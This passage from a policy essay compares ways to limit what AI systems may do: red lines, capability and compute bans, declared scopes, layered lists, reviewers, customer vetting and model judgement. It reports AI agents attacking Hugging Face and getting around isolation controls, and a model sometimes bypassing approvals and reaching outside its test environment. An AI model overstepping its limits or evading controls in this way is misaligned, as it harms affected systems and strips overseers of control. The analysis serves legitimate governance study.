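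The lawyer's illustrative examples for AI include autonomous replication and systematic deception, which are much less precisely defined than a quantity of plutonium. An inspector can weigh the plutonium, but would have to judge whether an agent that starts a second copy of itself to finish a job has replicated autonomously.

The same post overstates its case when it says the AI Act's list of banned practices takes effect only after a company has deployed a system and the harm has become measurable. The Act prohibits putting systems for these practices on the market, so a regulator can act on a sale before measuring any harm. The post is right that companies may still build them internally. This matters a great deal if a system might escape while its developer is testing it, though it matters little for a nudifier.

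ControlAI's list of prohibited capabilities has four entries: unbounded AIs, systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, systems that break out of their environments, and AIs that improve other AIs. The ban on surpassing human intelligence would be very hard to enforce. Miotti acknowledges on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that nobody has a proper way to measure intelligence, so a regulator could not confidently determine that a model had passed the threshold. Since ControlAI would let the regulator delete systems and pursue developers criminally, a vague threshold would be a serious problem for a company just below it.

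The ban on AIs improving AIs is easier to understand but hard to apply. Miotti thinks it clearly covers a model that helps considerably to develop its successor, and clearly does not cover software that transcribes a meeting about AI development. Courts would decide the cases in between. Many of those cases are now routine, and a strict reading would probably put leading developers in breach immediately. A policy framework annotated in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports early signs of AI speeding up its own development.

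A milder version allows for human approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should be able to improve itself or others without explicit human approval and assistance. The paper notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An engineer who approves 400 AI-written changes in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each, which is probably too short for the approval to be meaningful.

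Developers can accept a short list of red lines more easily than most alternatives. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* recommends concentrating on the highest-consequence risks without creating unnecessary barriers for companies that build on advanced models. With a short list, however, the public bears the risk of everything the legislature did not foresee.

### Could the presumption about silence go further?

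A broader law could be modelled on the presumption in the Commission's draft. It would treat any use that a developer could reasonably foresee and did not exclude as intended, and would require the developer to show that its system was safe for that use. The developer of an open assistant would then have to show that it was safe for writing wedding speeches as well as for recruitment, so legislators would probably want to limit the presumption to a list of serious risks, as the EU has done.

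Developers would respond by excluding as much as they could. The draft's consistency requirement limits this, because a company that excludes medical questions must also stop advertising how well its chatbot answers them. Giving up that advertising has a commercial cost, so the exclusion is more believable than one stated only in the terms of service.

Even so, the regulator is mainly checking documents. A company could describe its product perfectly well and still sell a chatbot that ranks job applicants whenever someone asks. To limit what the system does, the law would also have to require the system to decline excluded uses, and the regulator would then need the same tests as under the other rules.

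### Banning abilities, or the computing power behind them

A rule that a system must lack certain capabilities is stricter than a red line about behaviour. A ban on hacking other people's computers still lets a developer build a system that is good at hacking and keep it under control, but a ban on the ability to hack means the developer may not build that system at all. ControlAI calls all four of its entries "prohibited capabilities", but the list includes a behaviour (improving other AIs) as well as a capability (superintelligence).

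Beneficial and dangerous abilities often come together, as in a model that looks for security flaws, so a law against the dangerous ones would remove the beneficial ones too. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) objects more generally that there is no clear line between capability limits that guarantee good outcomes and limits with gaps, because nobody can fully know the consequences of an agent's actions. The same could be said of most safety rules, though, and a limit with gaps can still prevent many disasters.

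A bigger difficulty is that models become more capable over time. A few years ago, a developer could plausibly have made an inability argument about hacking for many general models. OpenAI can hardly make one for the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A law requiring systems to be unable to hack would have permitted general-purpose models when it passed and later prohibited the most capable ones, with no change to its text. OpenAI would need to make a control argument instead, but those agents also got around the controls meant to keep them apart.

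Developers already keep lists of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records commitments to halt development or deployment if capabilities of concern emerge before appropriate safeguards are in place. These commitments allow the capability once the safeguards exist, and the developer decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A law could leave the lists much as they are and give that decision to a regulator.

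Because abilities are hard to test, legislators may prefer to limit computing power, which an inspector can count. ControlAI would require a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and a separate one for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. A data centre performing 10¹⁷ operations a second would take just over three years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

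Aguirre favours computing caps because they are hard limits, while the lawyer's post predicts that companies will find ways round such blunt proxies. Both are probably right. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a fixed cap of 10²⁵ operations would allow abilities that once needed eight times as much computing. Miotti also regards computing power as only a proxy, though the best available. A cap can slow the arrival of dangerous abilities, but a regulator can't determine what a model can do just from how much computing went into it.

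### A declared scope that needs approval to widen

Under the remaining rule, a developer declares what its system is for and what the system can access, shows that it stays within those limits, and asks permission before extending them. The declaration need not list tasks. Apollo Research proposes limiting a system's deployment context, affordances (the tools and resources it can use) and permissions. For example, a developer might declare that its system answers employees' questions inside one company, can read but not change the company's files, and has no internet access.

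An inspector can check most of that by examining accounts and network settings, without deciding whether "appeal against a penalty" is part of "help with a tax return". The declaration permits a wide range of questions but limits the effects of a wrong answer. It doesn't prevent harm from text alone, such as instructions for making a poison, so the developer would still have to give evidence about dangerous knowledge.

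Approval matters because small additions can make a large difference. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes the effects that a system can produce from the effects that its governance covers. The uncontrolled risk lies in effects that the system can produce but its governance doesn't cover. The paper calls rules about effects that the system can't produce "theater". When a developer adds a tool, the system can immediately produce more effects, but the governance stays the same until someone revises the rules.

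An agent with five tools can use them in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, ignoring order, and adding a sixth tool raises this to 63. Most of the new combinations will be harmless. But a tool that reads private files and a tool that sends e-mail, each fairly safe alone, can together leak the files. A regulator reviewing a wider scope should therefore look at the combinations that include the new tool, rather than at the tool by itself.

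ControlAI's application licence comes close to this design. A new application would get automatic approval if it was substantially similar to one with an existing licence and had no significant capability upgrades. Without automatic approval, a backlog would build up, as it does for software updates without a trusted updater. Somebody would still have to check that any upgrade was insignificant, which brings back the problem of measuring capabilities.

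The law could also shorten the queue by covering fewer companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a statute on frontier AI, the most advanced kind, should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses, as American law often does in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A dentist's appointment assistant would then need no approval, while a large laboratory would have to declare the scope of systems it used only internally. However, the law would miss a small firm that connects a powerful model to dangerous tools.

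If a model turns out to have an ability that nobody knew about, its capabilities exceed the declaration even though the developer has changed nothing. Miotti's remark that developers may still be finding new capabilities after a year suggests that this will be common. A workable law would make the developer report the discovery and either block the ability or apply to add it to the declaration. It would not punish the developer for the discovery itself, because that would discourage anyone from looking.

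### Would a strict law ban general-purpose AI?

Critics can fairly object that the strictest rules amount to a ban. An assistant with a closed list of tasks is no longer general-purpose, and nobody can prove that a model trained on much of the internet has no dangerous abilities. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* made a similar point in 2016, arguing that an agent with an impoverished intelligence is much less likely to count as a general one. On this view, it would be more honest to prohibit general-purpose AI than to permit it subject to an impossible proof.

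ControlAI replies that it wants to stop superintelligence rather than AI in general. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on building new American data centres, partly because it would not address the risks directly. ControlAI also told the US government that narrow AI could still support cancer research, economic growth and national security. Aguirre makes the same case for "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it does not combine autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence.

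These replies show that a great deal of useful AI would remain available. But a cancer detector and a protein predictor would not replace a general assistant for someone who uses it for 20 unrelated things each week. Miotti answers more directly that general systems could be bounded in principle, at least short of full superintelligence, and that although nobody has done it yet, a legal requirement would push developers to find a way.

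Miotti may be right, but until someone succeeds, a rule requiring proof would keep the strongest general models off the market. Supporters of such a rule should accept and defend this consequence, since their argument about bridges implies it. An engineer who can't calculate what load a bridge will bear doesn't get permission to build it and find out. Whether that standard is reasonable for AI depends on how likely disaster is and how much people would lose by waiting, and choosing one kind of list over another can't answer either question.

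*Safe AI should be bounded and multi-agent* suggests a way to keep much of the generality. Developers would limit each agent's capabilities, tools and resources, and combine the agents in a way people can understand, so that the group could do what no single agent could. One agent might read invoices, another check them against orders, and a third prepare payments for a person to approve. An inspector could examine each agent separately, and a fault in one would not give it the abilities of the others.

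But the group may be unbounded even if each agent in it is bounded, as when OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents worked together against Hugging Face. Limits on each agent would have to be combined with limits on what agents may pass to one another, and a safety case would have to cover the whole group. This is easier when the channels between agents are few and fixed, as they are for the three invoice agents, than when any agent can recruit any other for any task a customer requests.

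The objection that the law would be a hidden ban is therefore strong against a closed list of tasks, and against a requirement that the most capable models lack abilities they plainly have. It is much weaker against the presumption about silence, which an open assistant can satisfy by accepting extra duties. Its strength against a declared scope is somewhere in between, depending on how broad a scope the regulator will approve and how good the evidence has to be.

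## Can the two lists be combined, or replaced by judgement?

Whichever kind of list a law requires, developers and deployers can add their own. They can also send unlisted uses to a reviewer, limit sensitive abilities to vetted users, or let the model judge each case. Companies already use all four arrangements, sometimes in the same product.

### Three layers of lists

In a layered arrangement, the law prohibits some uses, the developer prohibits more, and the deployer permits only its own tasks within what remains. If L is the set of uses that the law prohibits, D the developer's denylist and A the deployer's allowlist, the system may do only

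A ∖ (L ∪ D).

Any layer can block a request, and the others cannot override it. The combined rule therefore blocks unlisted uses by default, even though two of its three layers are denylists.

Suppose a hospital uses Claude for computer security, and an employee asks it to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. The employee wants to prove that the hospital's appointment system has such a flaw. The law prohibits breaking into other people's computers, but the hospital owns this system and has authorised the test, so the request passes the first layer.

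The second layer is the developer's. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that customers may use that generally available model to find flaws in software but not to develop exploits for them. To develop exploits, the hospital needs Red Team Access, one of three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which relaxes Claude's security safeguards for vetted customers. Suppose the hospital has this access. Every tier still prohibits some activities, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, but this request involves neither.

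The hospital controls the third layer, because its administrator decides which staff get access. If the administrator has given access only to the four testers, a tester gets the exploit but a programmer who maintains the appointment system does not, even though neither the law nor Anthropic prohibits the request.

The layers work less well if the appointment system belongs to a supplier who never agreed to the test. The attack is then illegal, but Claude may still write the same exploit, because the request may not reveal who owns the system.

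Adding layers also increases mistaken refusals. If each layer refuses 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, the three together refuse about 6%. The customer may not know which layer refused the request. Anthropic advises blocked customers to ask their administrator whether they have access, then check that they are in the right workspace, and then that their tier covers the work.

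The main weakness of layering is that the layers can miss the same harmful uses. If each layer missed one harmful use in ten, only one in 1,000 would get past all three, provided the misses were independent. They aren't independent when one layer copies another. The EU's list of banned practices omitted nudifiers, and a developer whose policy simply followed that list would have omitted them too. The deployer's allowlist avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the harm. The hospital has that protection, but someone who uses a developer's own chatbot doesn't, because there is no separate deployer to add a third layer.

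### Who answers for a gap?

Contracts tend to make the customer responsible. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the customer to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party makes OpenAI pay. The programme's allowlist contains only the research described in the customer's approved application, so any other use is a breach, and the customer pays for harm it causes.

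A similar clause attached to a denylist would help the developer much less. A harmful use that nobody thought to prohibit doesn't break any term, so the clause would not apply. The injured person would have to persuade a court that the developer or the deployer had been careless, and may recover nothing if the law has a gap too.

It would make more sense to assign each gap to whoever can best close it. The hospital knows which of its staff should be testing systems. Anthropic can see a new kind of abuse spreading across thousands of customers, which no single hospital can. Only a legislature can bind a developer that has no policy.

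### Asking a reviewer

The earlier threshold for refusing unlisted uses compared permission, worth (1 − q)B − qH on average, with refusal, worth nothing. A third option is to ask someone, at a cost of c. A reviewer who never errs lets every harmless use through and stops every harmful one, so review is worth

(1 − q)B − c.

Review is better than permission when c < qH, the expected damage it prevents, and better than refusal when c < (1 − q)B, the expected benefit it preserves. With q = 2%, H = 50 and B = 1, these limits are 1.00 and 0.98, so review is the best option when c is below 0.98, which is almost the whole benefit of a harmless use.

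The table shows how the limits change with q, again with H = 50 and B = 1.

| Share of unlisted uses that are harmful (q) | Review beats permission if c is below | Review beats refusal if c is below | Most that review is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 45 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two limits are equal when q = B / (B + H), which is the threshold. Review is therefore most valuable when the choice between permitting and refusing is closest, and has very little value when nearly all unlisted uses are harmless or nearly all are harmful.

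Real reviewers make mistakes, so they are worth less than perfect ones. The fallible reviewer in the earlier example produced a net gain of 831 per 1,000 uses, and so is worth at most 0.831 per use.

Anthropic uses all three options in its security programme. Approved customers may use Claude on their own systems without asking again. To use it for security work for clients, they must apply separately for each service, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a customer's clients prompt the model themselves.

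### What if millions of requests need review?

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day and 1% of them need human review. At two minutes each, reviewing those million requests takes about 33,000 hours a day, or more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days. At $30 an hour, each review costs $1. If a harmless answer is worth ten cents to the person who asked, paying a dollar to approve it is much worse than refusing it.

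So human review suits decisions worth at least several dollars, such as whether a company may launch a new product, but not ordinary requests to a chatbot. Even those decisions can be delayed. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Red Team Access within two weeks but warns that high demand is making reviews take longer, though there must be far fewer applications from organisations than requests those organisations will make.

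Software can reduce the cost by picking out suspicious requests for people to examine. Anthropic's security programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Under a newer system, which Anthropic says it developed with more than 100 customers, the customer stores the data and by default does any human review itself. This protects the customer's privacy and saves Anthropic the labour, but it relies on the customer to notice and act on misuse by its own employees.

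A reviewer can also make one decision that covers many later requests. A $1 decision that settles 1,000 requests costs a tenth of a cent per request. But someone or something then has to recognise which later requests are of the same kind, which raises the problem of task individuation again.

A developer can sometimes avoid the staff time and delay of a review by having a weaker model answer instead. Fable 5.1 passes several kinds of security request, including requests for exploits, to Anthropic's less capable Opus models. To use invented percentages, suppose a weaker model gives harmless users 60% of the benefit and lets harmful users do 10% of the damage. With q = 2%, H = 50 and B = 1, passing a request on is worth 0.588 − 0.1 = 0.488. A perfect review is worth 0.98 minus the value lost to staff time and delay, so passing the request on is better if that loss is more than 0.492.

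### Vetting people instead of requests

Developers can also review each customer once and then answer most of that customer's requests. Two people might send Claude identical requests for an exploit, one to test a hospital's defences and the other to rob the hospital. A developer that has vetted only the first person can answer that person and refuse the second without working out what either of them intends.

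The developer still asks about purpose, but on an application form, where it can ask for evidence. Anthropic asks an in-house red team for the name of its leader, proof of the organisation's security programme, confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates. In biology, OpenAI checks that the proposed research fits the institution's mission.

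OpenAI's security programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, whose current terms are on an OpenAI help page. It also offers access to a specialised model described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

| Programme | Who may apply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, checking suspected flaws |
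| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individual adults | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and specialised security models |
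| OpenAI, biology research access | Organisations | General models for the research described in the application |
| OpenAI, GPT‑Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide | A specialised life sciences model |

Anthropic also has a life sciences programme, developed with the US government, which had enrolled only its first participants when Fable 5.1 came out.

Approval makes a great difference to what a model will do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports a test of requests for advanced security work, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, responded to 95% of them, the version for Daybreak Blue to 2%, and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%. OpenAI intends the Blue version for work that is more defensive than the test covered, so its low rate doesn't mean it is useless.

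Every tier of Anthropic's programme still has a denylist, which includes any request with a stated malicious purpose. A vetted customer's access can still be misused, because an employee may turn to crime or a thief may steal a password. OpenAI requires biology customers to watch for misuse by insiders and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. It also makes Daybreak customers responsible for staying within their approved scope, since it can't easily check who owns every system they test. The best argument for this arrangement is that the developer has each vetted customer's name, address and signature, so it knows whom to pursue.

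### What vetting costs outsiders

Vetting some customers raises the share of harmful requests among everyone else's. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests for exploits are harmful, and vetted customers make 500 of the harmless ones. Of the other 500 requests, 20 are still harmful, so q rises from 2% to 4%. With H = 50 and B = 1, refusing those 500 avoids a net loss of 520. A developer with a good vetting programme therefore has more reason to refuse unvetted customers, even though 480 of the 500 requests it refuses in this example are harmless.

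Many of those strangers work alone. Neither company accepts individual applications for its red team tier. An independent researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for Blue users. According to OpenAI, an individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key even for Blue.

A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent contract, test report or client reference. These are reasonable signs of honesty, but they favour firms that already have clients over new competitors.

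Biologists have had to wait longer. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research, because it passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also concedes that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. A laboratory with a service agreement and a compliance office can seek an exception much more easily than a doctoral student.

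Lists of who may use a model can also depend on nationality, but they work only if the developer can tell who is on them. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, only to a set of US organisations. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two earlier models. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

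Access has widened since the first programmes. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By October, an individual bug hunter could apply for Defense Access, which includes newer Mythos models, and expect an answer in two days. But Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Outsiders who think a company has set the wrong limits can do little except apply again.

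### Leaving the decision to the model

A list, a reviewer and a vetting programme all move decisions away from the model, but the companies' published rules for model behaviour still leave it many decisions. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude sets a few absolute prohibitions and leaves everything else to Claude's judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above a deployer's instructions, and a deployer's above a user's. Under Microsoft's draft code of September 2026, it is better for a model to fail a task than to work around a rule.

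Ranking instructions and using judgement solve different problems. If a bank tells its assistant to discuss only banking and a customer asks for a poem, the two instructions conflict, and a ranking that puts the bank first resolves the conflict. Ranking doesn't help when no instruction or list covers a request, but a model can still use judgement to decide how to respond.

The preference for failure matters most for agents. Suppose an agent is preparing a sales report and lacks permission to open one of the files, but finds a colleague's password in an e-mail. Neither list mentions passwords found in e-mails. An agent that would rather fail than use the password leaves the report unfinished and explains why, and the company loses an afternoon at worst. The agent still has to distinguish a rule from an ordinary obstacle, because an agent that gave up whenever a file was missing would not be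 very useful.

Writing down a preference doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face knowingly went beyond their instructions. Anthropic reports some progress. Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than Mythos 5 to try to reach resources outside its test environment when given impossible tasks. The new model could still sometimes bypass approvals, and Anthropic tested fewer impossible tasks than it would have liked.

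Reif, a former president of MIT, wants a very short list of absolute prohibitions that a senator, a schoolteacher and a welder would all understand. A human supervisor would judge behaviour that is objectionable only in some cases. He argues in *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* that people can treat rules buried in long documents as negotiable, and that ordinary citizens must be able to recognise a breach.

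That is a good argument for short rules, but some of the rules Reif suggests are unclear. "Do not deceive" might forbid a decoy server that security staff set up to fool intruders. "Do not cause harm" has the same defect as a catch-all ban on "other harmful uses". The human supervisor is also a reviewer, with all the drawbacks of review, and a member of the public chatting to an assistant has no supervisor.

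### When is it cheaper to decide case by case?

The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two approaches in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule, such as a 55 mph speed limit, settles what is permitted before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves part of that decision until afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply and make it harder for people to know in advance what is permitted. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth writing for situations that come up often, and that standards are cheaper for rare and varied ones.

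In a simplified version, writing a rule costs F, applying it costs R per case, and applying a standard costs S per case. The rule is cheaper when the number of cases n satisfies

n > F / (S − R).

If a rule takes 40 hours to write and one minute to apply, while a standard takes five minutes to apply, the rule saves time overall after 600 cases. There are easily more than 600 requests for computer viruses. There may be fewer requests to help a novelist write a convincing forged will, so a developer would probably do better to leave those to judgement.

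AI changes the calculation because a model can make a judgement in seconds. If judging a case takes only 1.2 seconds longer than applying a rule, the same rule must be applied to 120,000 cases before it saves as much time as it took to write. By this calculation, a developer should write far fewer rules than a legislature does. However, the calculation leaves out mistakes in applying a standard and the work of finding them, which a faster model doesn't necessarily reduce.

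### Why judgement is harder to audit

An auditor who checks whether a model followed a standard has to make each judgement again and may get it wrong. Suppose a model makes the wrong decision in 1% of cases. If the rule depends on a plain fact, such as whether a customer is on an approved list, an auditor who makes no mistakes will disagree with the model in 1% of cases, and in 2% if the model's error rate doubles.

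Now suppose the decision calls for judgement and the auditor independently gets 10% of cases wrong. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.8%

of cases. If the model becomes twice as bad, the figure rises only to 11.6%. The auditor needs roughly ten times as many transcripts to notice the change, and can't tell from any one disagreement who made the mistake.

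People can also persuade a model to change its judgement. If a false story works once in every 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a good reason to keep absolute prohibitions for weapons that could kill thousands of people. A model that considers no exceptions can't be talked into one, though it may still fail to recognise a disguised request.

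A developer can reduce the difficulty by watching which judgements recur and writing rules for them. Fable 5's security safeguards blocked a lot of defensive work. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic set a clearer rule that allowed finding flaws but not writing exploits, and it told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. An auditor can check this rule more easily than a ban on "harmful security work", but a working exploit is sometimes the clearest proof that a flaw exists.
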